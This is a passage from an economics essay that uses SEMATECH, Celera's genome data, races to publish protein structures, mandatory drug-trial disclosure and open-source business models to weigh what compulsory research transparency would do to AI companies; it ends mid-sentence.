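In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies that were losing ground to Japanese competitors founded a joint research organisation called SEMATECH. Each contributed 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the US government paid about half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. Member companies lent SEMATECH more than half of its technical staff, who took what they learned back with them. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing processes and equipment and could not design or sell chips. At first, it licensed its results only to members for two years, then let other American firms use them.

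SEMATECH could have changed research spending in either direction, as Irwin and Klenow (1996) explain in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. It might have committed companies to pay for research that each would otherwise have left to the others, in which case spending would have gone up. If its main effect was to stop them from all doing the same research, spending would have gone down. They tested this with data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, using the equation

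research / sales = b · membership + c · last year's research / sales + company, year and age effects

In most estimates, the share of sales that companies spent on research was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower while they were members. A 1.4-point cut came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending by the companies in the sample.

In Irwin and Klenow's simplest model, a small contribution could lead to a larger saving. If each of the 14 members has sales of $1 billion and contributes $10 million, and the government matches the money, SEMATECH has $280 million to spend. If every dollar SEMATECH spends replaces 8.6 cents of a member's own research, the member saves $24 million. After subtracting its contribution, it spends $14 million less, or 1.4% of its sales. Shared research can therefore save a company money even if it is much less useful to the company than its own research,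 because the company pays only a small part of the cost.

Flamm and Wang found problems with the estimate when they reanalyzed the original data in *SEMATECH Revisited*. The published tables had mixed up some of the results, and one estimate, a cut of about one percentage point, came out close to zero when they recalculated it. The sample also included 12 companies that had no direct part in making or designing chips. When they added more companies and extended the data to 1998, the results still suggested that members had cut their research somewhat, but the margins of error were very wide.

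It is harder to say whether progress suffered. After 1988, output per worker grew faster than before at member companies and slightly more slowly than before at other companies, but Irwin and Klenow found these figures too erratic to support a conclusion. The American chip industry recovered in the same years, but a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors could explain most of the recovery. The members seem to have valued the results, since they kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996 and contributed more than before.

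Companies can also spend less without doing less useful research if they duplicate less of each other's work. Flamm and Wang add that the savings would make the industry more profitable and could attract new companies, which would do their own research.

SEMATECH's members still did most of their research privately. After 1988, they spent about 11% of their sales on research and had to give SEMATECH only 1%. They shared methods for making chips but kept competing on the chips themselves, so SEMATECH is evidence about partial sharing in a closed group. Total research transparency would leave AI companies much less private research to compete with, and it would give outsiders the same access as the companies that had paid for the research.

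### When refinement is not enough

The table compares the three cases.

| | Programming contest | Cornish engines | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Best score of 100 with sharing, 71 without | Average duty rose from 19 million to over 50 million in about 30 years | Unknown |
| Spending | About half as many hours | No separate research budget to cut | Members probably spent less |
| Variety | 19 approaches instead of 27 | One main design, with some rivals | Nobody measured it |
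| What rivals competed on | Prizes and rank | Reputation and commissions | Chips and private research |

Progress was fast in the contest and in Cornwall, where people were improving something that already worked. Early sharing suits such problems because everyone can start from the best version so far. But if that version is a dead end, sharing can lead everyone into it. If each approach has a 1% chance of containing a breakthrough, 27 approaches give a 24% chance of finding at least one, while 19 give 17%. Two weeks was probably too short for an unusual idea to catch up with a well-developed one, so the contest provides little evidence about whether the secret group's extra variety would have led to better results later.

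In principle, sharing could increase variety, because companies that see what their rivals are doing can deliberately try something else. The programmers did not do this, probably because improving the leader's code was the easiest way to win a prize. AI companies might behave the same way if customers mainly rewarded them for scoring slightly higher than their rivals on the same tests.

Cornish engineers kept experimenting with alternatives to the standard design, even though they could all see which engines performed best. Nuvolari thinks this probably kept them from settling on a design too early. The large number of mines may have helped, because each mine chose its own engineer and an unusual design needed only one willing customer. By contrast, very few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, and if two or three of them switched to the same approach, much of the field's variety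 would disappear. Progress in the Cornish engines also slowed after about 1846, when engineers seem to have used up most of what high-pressure steam could offer. By then they had shared reports openly for thirty-five years without finding a successor to it.

SEMATECH suggests that companies can share the groundwork and still develop different things. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must finish the same preliminary projects before each can start on its own idea. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, and each company's own project costs another $50 million and would earn $90 million. A company working alone would spend $110 million to earn $90 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million, and both projects go ahead. Sharing then leads companies to try more new ideas, but only because each can still profit from its own.

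AI research includes both kinds of work. Companies improve training recipes in many small steps, and early sharing would probably speed that up. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains it could explain to two larger changes, one of which was the switch to transformers. If the next large change depends on a company spending years on an idea its rivals consider unpromising, a rule that made the company disclose the idea as soon as it began to work would give it less reason to fund the research. The same would apply to safety research if current methods for making models reliable turned out to be a dead end.

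## Does open science advance faster, and does it end races?

Companies usually share their methods only when the law requires it or when they expect something in return, while academic scientists compete to publish theirs. Scientists can rarely sell a theorem or the discovery of a gene, so their main reward is credit, which brings them jobs, grants and prizes. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this recognition is the only property right scientists have in their discoveries. An AI company that publishes a training method, by contrast, gives up some of the commercial advantage it gets from that method.

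Science therefore avoids much of the conflict Arrow described between rewarding a discovery and letting everyone use it. But somebody else, usually a government or a university, has to pay for the research.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists gain from publishing first, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require biologists to upload a structure before publication, and the archive usually hides it for two to six months until the paper appears. If two teams upload the same protein before either has published, they have been racing, usually without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

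The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. In a survey, 822 structural biologists overestimated the penalty, guessing on average that losing would reduce a paper's citations by 59%. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

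Credit gives scientists a reason to publish finished work, but not to share it earlier. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulated their findings before a journal published them.

### Free genes and Celera's genes

In 1996, the heads of the largest laboratories in the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences online within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

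The project had begun in 1990 and was scheduled to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised an earlier draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued until April 2003 and resequenced all of Celera's genes.

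Until the public project sequenced a gene, Celera controlled its data on that gene by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access and needed a further licence to sell anything they developed from it. They paid even though everyone knew the same data would be free by 2003.

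Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared what happened to the two sets of genes.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average publications, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Celera's contracts do not explain all of this difference. The public laboratories had prioritized genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

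Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that publications on a gene rose in the first year after it became free. Her most convincing comparison is between the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 and the 635 that it reached in 2003. Scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Annual publications on the two groups soon evened out, but knowledge of what the genes did still lagged in the later group. The results are consistent with the extra year under contract causing a loss of a year's research that scientists never made up. She estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by 20–30%.

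Celera's contract could slow academics down even though it let them use the data for free. One scientist told Williams that she was not sure she could share the data with her graduate students. Others may have hoped to sell a test one day, which would have required a licence. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and could have copied the idea.

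Some researchers may have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case the total loss was smaller. The figures also leave out Celera's effect on the public project. Many observers thought the project sped up because of competition from Celera, which expected to profit from secrecy. If so, research on most genes could start up to two years earlier, which might easily outweigh a delay on the 6% of genes that Celera held. Williams suggests that a government could have had both faster sequencing and open data by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

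### Why gene patents had less effect

Patents on genes do not seem to have slowed research in the same way. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later research or investment.

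Both results can be right, because a patent restricts what people may do with a gene but not what they can learn about it. Anyone can read the sequence in a published patent and start thinking about experiments. Researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, and then could not share it. This explanation fits surveys by John Walsh and colleagues, cited by Williams, which found that biomedical researchers tended to change their projects when they could not get the data, software or materials they needed.

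The studies also compare different things. Celera's genes became completely free for anyone to use once the public project sequenced them, but a gene in a rejected application might still be covered by somebody else's patent, which would make the effect of patents harder to detect.

For AI, this suggests that outsiders gain most from being able to see a method and try it out, and that letting the inventor keep some commercial rights might not hurt them much. Since patents on training methods are hard to enforce, a government could pair publication with some other reward, such as the lump sum Williams suggests.

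### Cheaper mice and new questions

Geneticists breed mice with altered genes to study diseases such as cancer. The chemical company DuPont held rights to some kinds of these mice, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that made them cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover.

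Researchers who had not worked with the mice before entered the field, and the research became more varied. Citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% relative to the others, according to Williams's summary of an early version. In a working paper, Murray and colleagues attributed the increase in follow-on research mainly to this wider exploration.

For example, suppose a laboratory must spend $20,000 on fees and paperwork to use a mouse. A routine follow-up experiment is worth $50,000, so the laboratory runs it. An unusual idea has a 10% chance of producing something worth $150,000, so its expected value is only $15,000 and the laboratory drops it. If access becomes free, both are worth trying. An access fee most discourages work on ideas that will probably fail, which include many of the most original ones.

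Sharing narrowed the range of approaches people tried in the programming contest, where everyone was working on the same problem. Biologists who get the same mouse can each study a different question, and they earn little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. The agreements also gave them a finished tool rather than a rival's partial answer to their own question.

Publishing an AI training method could make research more varied across the field but less varied among the companies building the most capable models. A university laboratory might use the method to study something it could not afford to study before, while the largest companies all use it to raise their scores on the same tests.

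Losing a race can also push scientists to do something different. Hill and Stein studied teams that had run their experiments but not finished their structures when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already uploaded their structures when they lost. They added further structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein did, since the rival had already published its shape. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure as a starting point for their own.

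Murray and colleagues found no fall in the number of new engineered mice, so openness did not seem to discourage the people who made them. But academics who create a mouse for their own research can gain credit when others use it. A company that pays for research in order to sell the result would have more to lose from openness.

### Racing to publish

Scientists hurry to be the first to publish a protein structure, even though anyone can use it once it is public. This is a good reason to doubt that compulsory publication would stop AI companies from racing.

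Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe the choice a scientist faces about how long to work on a project:

expected reward = P · Q(m) · e^(−rm) · [π · w + (1 − π) · l]

P is the project's potential value, and Q(m) is the quality of the work after m months. Quality rises with time, but more and more slowly. The term e^(−rm) makes later rewards worth less. π is the chance of finishing first, w is the winner's share of the credit, and l is the loser's share. Taking more time improves quality but lowers π if someone else might be working on the same project.

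Suppose a paper would get 100 citations if it came first and 79 if it came second, and another month of work would add about one citation. The month is worthwhile unless it raises the risk of losing by more than about 5 percentage points. A scientist who believes that losing would mean 59 fewer citations should skip the extra month if it raises the risk by more than about 1.7 points. Scientists who overestimate the penalty for losing can therefore race harder than the actual rewards justify.

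The model also predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, because they attract the most competitors. Hill and Stein tested this on about 20,000 proteins whose structures nobody had published before. They measured importance by predicting each paper's citations from facts known in advance, such as whether the protein was human and how many papers had already discussed it. They counted a race whenever a second team had uploaded its structure of the same protein before the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the upload, which leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals. They measured quality by how detailed the X-ray data were and how well the proposed structure fit them, which authors could not manipulate because the archive calculates or checks both.

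Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were about 60% more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th percentile, although their chance was still only about 10%. Teams finished the more important proteins two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might just be harder to get right. Allowing for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also used a group of scientists with much less reason to race, the structural genomics consortia. Their job is to fill gaps in the archive, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work should have suffered just as much on important proteins:

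effect of racing = gap at ordinary laboratories − gap at the consortia

For quality, this is −0.65 − (−0.26), or about −0.4 standard deviations. The difference in speed is clearer. Ordinary laboratories spent about two and a half months less on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the consortia spent nearly two months more. Racing therefore cut the time by over four months, or about 20%. The consortia may also have cared a little about being first, so the true effects could be larger.

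Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a competitor was very unlikely said they would finish in 17 months, while those told that one was almost certain said 11 months. The second group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Another survey of more than 8,000 scientists found similar responses in most of the other fields it covered, from ecology to optics. These answers are hypothetical, but they agree with the archive data.

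Racing got results out sooner, but other teams often had to redo the work. Later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. A better structure usually needs a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including some that teams probably had other reasons to redo.

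These scientists shared their results only at the end, so the evidence is strongest against the idea that publishing finished work stops a race. Total research transparency would also let competitors watch each other's progress. Something similar happened in the early days of structural biology, when scientists would announce that they had grown crystals of a protein and others usually left them to work out its structure. That ended many races early, but only because rivals agreed to stay away. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, the custom broke down and scientists became secretive. AI companies that could see a rival nearing a breakthrough might just as easily speed up.

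### What would AI companies race for?

An AI company that had to publish everything would lose much of the profit from its discoveries, but it could still get credit for them. Hill and Stein set out the conditions under which credit should lead to rushed work in other fields. Researchers have to agree beforehand on which projects are important, they have to lose something by coming second, and quality has to depend more on steady work than on lucky breakthroughs.

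AI companies probably meet the first condition when they try to make training cheaper or improve scores on well-known tests. They are less likely to race towards something like the transformer, because few people would have known beforehand that it was worth racing for.

How much a company loses by coming second would depend partly on recruitment. A company known for discoveries should find it easier to hire good researchers, who would want credit for its next discovery. But researchers take their reputations with them when they leave, and public research would show competitors whom to hire, so the company would keep only part of the credit for research it funded.

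Investors might matter more because the sums are so large. If being first with an important method raised the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, the company would gain $5 billion, fifty times Amodei's figure of $100 million for a secret method. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real effect could be much smaller if investors knew that every competitor would be using the method the following week. They might still take the discovery as a sign that the company would make more, but if all research were public, they could also judge its researchers directly.

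Well-known companies might lose less by coming second. In Hill and Stein's data, a team with a strong reputation got 65% of the combined citations when it beat a little-known team. When the little-known team won, it got only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. If credit for AI advances is divided the same way, a leading company could spend longer on testing without losing much of its reputation, while a start-up would gain less from being first.

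The condition about steady work matters most for safety. Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a company in a hurry can skip some of the tests, much as the biologists uploaded protein structures that needed more work. Another laboratory could redo a poor structure for about $120,000, but a failure in a widely used AI system might do irreversible harm.

Companies would probably still race for credit to some extent, but I expect that race to be weaker than one for profit, because credit is most of what a scientist gains from a discovery and only a small part of what a company gains.

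But even a modest reward can make people hurry. The biologists stood to lose about a fifth of their citations if a rival published first, and that was enough to make them spend about a fifth less time on important proteins. Some journals have tried to weaken this incentive by promising to treat a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same result. Governments would find it much harder to make investors and talented researchers value the company that came second.

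## What did publishing drug-trial results do to rival firms?

The evidence from patents and academic science is mostly about sharing successes, because firms rarely patent something that doesn't work and scientists get little credit for failed experiments. But American law requires drug companies to post the results of most clinical trials, whether or not the drug worked. Rivals with similar drugs can then see which ideas to avoid.

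### What drug companies must publish

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 checks its safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 gives the first real test of whether it works in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tests it in up to 3,000. Only about a quarter to a third of the drugs that enter Phase 2 do well enough to go further, according to Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*.

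Since 2000, anyone has been able to look up drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website. At first, companies had to register only trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 extended the requirement to most trials from Phase 2 onwards. Companies had to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results, including side effects, within a year of finishing. But they did not have to post results for drugs the FDA never approved, so they could keep many failures secret.

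A second regulation, the Final Rule, removed that exemption for trials that finished on or after 18 January 2017. It also made companies publish their full trial plans and more detail about deaths and side effects. The European Medicines Agency, under its own policy, began in 2016 to publish the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug.

Companies do not have to publish how they manufacture a drug, and a rival that reads the trial results cannot simply start selling the same product, because patents usually protect the compound. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the FDA also typically gives the developer of a newly approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights.

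### How many companies complied

Many companies ignored the 2007 deadline. Capkun and Wang, in *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, cite an estimate that 83% of trials missed it. Other estimates are lower, partly because researchers disagreed about which trials the Act covered. Hsu and colleagues cite one count in which 40% of company trials reported on time and a National Institutes of Health count in which 52% did.

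The government could fine a company $10,000 for each day it was late publishing trial results, but it fined nobody in the first seven years. A full year of fines would have come to $3.65 million, while a Phase 2 trial costs between $13 million and $80 million, according to estimates collected in *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021). Some companies might therefore have paid the fine to keep a useful result from their rivals.

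Companies also seem to have chosen which results to withhold. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that a company became 13% less likely to report its results after the FDA approved a competitor's drug. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that companies reported less in more competitive markets and showed several signs of trying to limit what rivals could learn.

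Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) found in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* that companies published less when their rivals had already published the results of more closely related trials, especially if many competing trials were under way. Companies that met the one-year deadline often did so just before it expired, which suggests they valued the extra months. The public record was therefore probably least complete in crowded fields, where rivals had the most to learn from it.

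Cunningham and colleagues found that under the Final Rule, companies made the results of 78% of Phase 2 trials public within two years of finishing, up from 68%. The share rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. But many sponsors still didn't comply. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's magazine, cites a report in *Science* on 4,700 trials that finished in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors had reported fewer than half of them on time and had posted nothing for 31.6%.

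### When a rival's drug fails

The failure of a rival's drug is good news for a company if it means less competition, but bad news if it suggests that the company's own drug will fail too. Krieger measured which effect was stronger in 10,639 Phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, where a project is one drug for one disease. Companies mostly announced failures in press releases, financial filings and lists of drugs in development, so the study shows how useful news of a failure is, whether or not the law requires companies to disclose it.

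Krieger compared drug projects whose rivals had given up in the previous six months with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news.

| Drug the rival gave up on | Change in how often companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological approach | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same biological approach | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different biological approach | No clear change |

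Companies normally dropped about 1.2% of projects each quarter, so a rise of 109% means about 2.5%. The decision comes down to whether

chance of success × payoff − remaining cost

is more than the company could earn by doing something else. Suppose finishing a trial costs $50 million, and the drug has a 30% chance of earning $200 million. The company can expect to make $10 million, so it continues. If a rival's similar drug fails, the payoff might rise to $230 million because there is less competition, but the chance of success might fall to 20%. The company would then expect to lose $4 million and should stop. If the failed drug worked in a different way, the chance would stay at 30% and the expected profit would rise to $19 million.

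Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. To check for this, Krieger looked only at projects too young to have finished their own trials and found effects of about the same size. Some companies also said openly that they were responding to a rival's failure. In 2018, Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure, and Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of a drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

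Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from rivals' trial results, they would have dropped about 5% fewer projects and kept others going for longer, tying up more than $2 billion. This figure is rough because it assumes they would have started the same projects either way.

Being able to learn from rivals can draw companies into crowded fields. Projects with many rivals testing the same biological approach were about 24% more likely to end at any given point in Phase 2. Krieger suggests that companies take on weaker projects when they expect to learn soon from rivals' results whether to stop. That makes sense for each company, but together they may test too many versions of the same idea and neglect others.

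Cunningham and colleagues found that success also attracted companies to an approach. Companies were more likely to start a Phase 2 trial after other companies' drugs with the same biological mechanism had succeeded, and less likely after such drugs had failed. For drugs that treated similar conditions, companies were less likely to start a trial after a rival's success, which meant more competition, and more likely after a rival's failure.

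### Fewer projects after 2007

Hsu and colleagues studied the 2007 Act using 6,537 drug projects from 2002 to 2012. Companies suspended many more projects after the Act, but the financial crisis began at about the same time. To separate the two effects, they relied on an earlier change. Academic researchers had already started to reveal more about their trials because leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. The Act should therefore have revealed more about diseases for which companies ran nearly all the trials.

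Companies' yearly chance of suspending a project rose by about half a percentage point, from an average of 11%, for every 20-percentage-point increase in the share of a disease's trials that companies ran. They also started 6.5% fewer new projects. Companies that had few recent successes or were short of money reacted most, which fits the idea that they were learning from rivals' failures. Companies' investment also followed their stock-market value more closely, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that they were choosing projects better.

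Capkun and colleagues also found that companies abandoned more ongoing trials when more of their rivals published closely related results. Hsu and colleagues argue that companies learned from detailed reports of failed trials, but the Act did not require results for drugs that never won approval, which include most failures. Companies may instead have learned from registered trial designs or from results that others posted voluntarily. Registration did rise, from 13.6% to 70.2% of the trials that the Act covered, according to one study that Hsu and colleagues cite.

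### Waiting for someone else's result

The Final Rule is a better test of publishing failed trials, because it applied to unapproved drugs and companies reported more failures. It may also have given companies a reason to wait. If a rival will soon have to publish the result of a similar trial, a company can save money by seeing that result before starting its own.

Cunningham and colleagues model this choice. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of earning $100 million, so starting now is worth $10 million on average. A rival is about to test a similar drug. If the rival succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 65%, and its trial is worth $45 million. If the rival fails, the chance drops to 15% and the trial is not worth running. Seeing the result first therefore makes the project worth 30% of $45 million, or $13.5 million. If the rival publishes nothing, the project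 is still worth $10 million. If waiting also costs the company a fifth of the project's value, then

value of waiting = 0.8 × [α × 13.5 + (1 − α) × 10]

in millions of dollars, where α is the chance that the rival publishes. Waiting is worth $9.7 million if that chance is 60%, so the company should start now. At 75% it is worth $10.1 million, so the company should wait.

Company trials slowed down after the Final Rule. The typical Phase 2 trial took around 900 days, up from around 700. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than 50%. Companies also ran smaller cancer trials. Two years after a Phase 2 trial began, they were treating patients at fewer than 4 sites on average, down from about 8.

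Other things may have changed around 2017, and the slowdown began slightly earlier, after the government announced the rule but before it took effect. But two other results suggest that disclosure was at least part of the cause. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported many more results under the rule, but their trials slowed much less, if at all. And companies in cancer research slowed most when many related trials had finished but their results were not yet reported. After 2017, doubling the number of such trials reduced a company's monthly chance of completing its own trial by about a fifth, while before 2017 it made no clear difference.

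Companies may also have slowed their trials to keep their results from rivals for longer, since the deadline for publishing depends on when a trial ends. This motive is hard to separate from waiting to learn from rivals' results, but both would slow research.

Cunningham and colleagues show that publishing every result is not always best for society if it makes patients wait longer for good treatments.

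### Did drugs become safer?

If companies drop risky drugs sooner, the drugs that reach patients should be safer. Hsu and colleagues looked at reports of serious harm, such as deaths and hospital stays, that doctors and patients sent to the FDA. Drugs whose development began after the 2007 Act had about 89 fewer such reports per drug each year, a 49% reduction. This might exaggerate the improvement, because they didn't adjust for how many people took each drug, and a dangerous drug with few users will still have few reports.

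Bourveau, Capkun and Wang (2020), in *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results*, found that recalls rose at the companies the Act affected, as did complaints about side effects and faulty products. They count this as a benefit to consumers. People may report more problems when they know what to look for, so a rise in complaints does not necessarily mean products became more dangerous. Both studies could be right, since one compares newer drugs with older ones and the other follows companies over time. But neither can fully separate how much harm drugs caused from how much people reported.

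Even if the remaining drugs were safer, patients might lose treatments that companies gave up on. Hsu and colleagues compared the 20 diseases with the largest burden of death and disability. Between 2000 and 2016, that burden rose by 4% for the diseases where growth in drug projects slowed the most and fell by 8% for the others. But it fell by 9% for the diseases where reports of serious side effects had slowed the most and rose by 6% for the rest. These groups are small, and the comparison starts seven years before the Act, so it is weak evidence in either direction. Hsu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the overall effect on health.

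### Failed drugs and failed training runs

The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring companies to publish failed training runs and experiments. DeepSeek did some of this voluntarily when it reported two approaches to reasoning that had not worked. A company that publishes a failure saves its rivals from repeating it but does not give them a working model. It still gives up the advantage of knowing what to avoid, and failures were the results that drug companies were most reluctant to publish.

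AI failures may be harder to learn from than failed drug trials. A drug trial tests one or a few treatments for a particular disease, and rivals can tell whether their own drug works in a similar way. A training run combines data, a network design and many settings, and it can fail because of a bug or because the model was too small for a method to help. Krieger raises the same doubt about other products that combine many technologies, such as smartphones and self-driving cars. Rivals would probably need the details of the experiment, because a one-line report that a method had failed might mislead them into dropping a good idea.

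AI evaluation results, including dangerous behaviour found in testing, are more like the side effects in a trial report than successful training recipes are. A drug company can announce that its drug works and still be the only seller for years, but AI companies have no comparable protection for their methods. The drug studies therefore cannot show how much research AI companies would do if rivals could use each discovery immediately. Drug companies did start fewer projects after 2007, but apparently mainly because they learned which ones would fail, rather than because they lost the reward for success.

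Publishing failures could also affect the pace of AI differently from that of drug development. A drug company that abandons a trial may take years to bring another drug to the same stage, while an AI company that skips a useless training run can use the same chips for something else the next day, which would speed up research. Waiting for a rival's result would slow research, but companies would wait only if a training run was expensive enough and the result was likely to come soon. Total research transparency would shorten the wait by making results public immediately instead of a year later. But the leading developers are so close together that a company could lose its place by waiting even a short time.

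Disclosure would probably be harder to enforce in AI than in medicine. Drug companies register a trial before they know the result, so researchers could count the trials whose results were never reported. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar list of its experiments. A government could require companies to register their largest training runs in advance, since runs that need so much computing power are hard to hide. But companies also learn from thousands of small experiments, and an outsider couldn't tell if one was missing.

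## What do software firms compete on once the code is public?

A drug company can publish its trial results and still be the only seller of the drug. Companies that release open-source software give up most of that exclusivity, because they publish the source code (the human-readable text of a program) under a licence that lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and redistribute it. AI companies that had to publish methods they could not patent would be in a similar position, except that software companies choose which code to release.

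### Why companies pay for code their rivals can use

*The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) argues that individual programmers write open-source code in large part to help their careers. Everyone can see who wrote a good piece of code, so contributing to a well-known project impresses employers, much as publishing first helps a scientist.

Other contributors needed the program for their own use and, like the Cornish mine owners, lost no customers when somebody else's machine ran better. In 1994 Brian Behlendorf was running Wired magazine's website on free server software from the University of Illinois. Some of its developers had left to start the browser company Netscape, and those who remained were slow to respond to users' suggestions. Behlendorf and six other developers began collecting users' fixes themselves, and released the result as Apache in 1995. By September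 1999, 55% of public web servers ran it.

Companies that sell technology need another reason, and Lerner and Tirole found it in complements. Red Hat sells support for Linux, a free operating system, so it gains customers when more people use Linux. Intel sells processors, and would profit if buyers of personal computers could get a free operating system instead of paying for Windows. A company should release its own code if

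extra profit from the complement > profit lost on the released code

Suppose a company makes an annual profit of $100 million from servers and $20 million from the operating system that runs on them. If giving the operating system away would raise server profits by 25%, the company would gain $25 million and lose $20 million, so it should release the code. If the operating system made $40 million, the company should keep selling it. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected releases mainly from companies that were too small to compete in a market or had fallen far behind the leader, since they had little to lose. A law requiring publication would also apply to companies that would lose more than they gained from it.

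Releasing code doesn't guarantee that others will improve it. Netscape published part of its browser's code in 1998, and in the first two years outside developers contributed only about two dozen postings. Lerner and Tirole guessed that most of the exciting work was already finished and that programmers did not trust the company to keep everything public.

Companies can also learn by contributing to shared code. Nagle (2018) argues that companies that pay employees to do this get feedback from more experienced users, and then get more out of the code than competitors who only download it. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argue that firms do research partly to understand other people's research. The Linux Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 500 IT leaders and put the return on contributing at two to five times the cost. The foundation depends on companies contributing, so it has a reason to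 publish a high figure.

### How Red Hat made money from free code

Linux was free before Red Hat existed, so Red Hat never had secret code to lose. In the 1990s it could still sell the code because many people had slow internet connections and preferred to buy a box of disks. InternetNews' *Throwing Its Hat Into the Ring* gives the price as $79.95. When Red Hat went public in 1999, it warned investors that as connections got faster, more people would download the software and fewer would buy it, according to LWN's *Red Hat's IPO filing*.

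| | Year to February 1999 | Year to February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $10.8 million | $2.9 billion |
| Main product | Software sales, $10.0 million | Subscriptions, $2.6 billion |
| Everything else | Services, $0.8 million | Mainly training and consulting, $0.3 billion |

The later figures come from Red Hat's annual results. According to its *Form 10-K*, the report to investors for the year to February 2017, a subscription included a set level of support, security updates, other fixes and upgrades, compatibility with certified hardware and software, and some protection if somebody sued over ownership of the code.

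Customers could get nearly the same software as Red Hat's for free from CentOS, a project that rebuilt Red Hat's published code and that Red Hat later sponsored. Banks and government agencies still paid Red Hat because they wanted someone to call when a system failed, and because firms such as Oracle, SAP and Dell had certified their products to work with Red Hat's version. A competitor could copy the code quickly but would have to persuade all those firms to repeat their tests.

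Support was not exclusive to Red Hat either. In 1999 Red Hat agreed to share the work of supporting its customers with IBM and Compaq, and to share the revenue from that work with IBM. Companies in this market competed on how well they supported a product that none of them owned.

In June 2023 Red Hat restricted the exact source code of its main product to customers and partners, while continuing to publish the code that goes into the next version. It objected to companies that rebuilt and resold its work without adding anything. So even Red Hat wanted to keep the finished, tested combination of code away from rivals. AI developers that publish open-weight models may also keep part of their product from rivals.

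### How much free code is worth to other firms

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in 2024 what it would cost to replace the most widely used open-source software. They combined two datasets, as The Decoder describes: one records the open-source code inside companies' products, and the other records the code that runs on their websites. They estimated the cost of writing each package from its length and from programmers' wages, then added up the costs in two ways:

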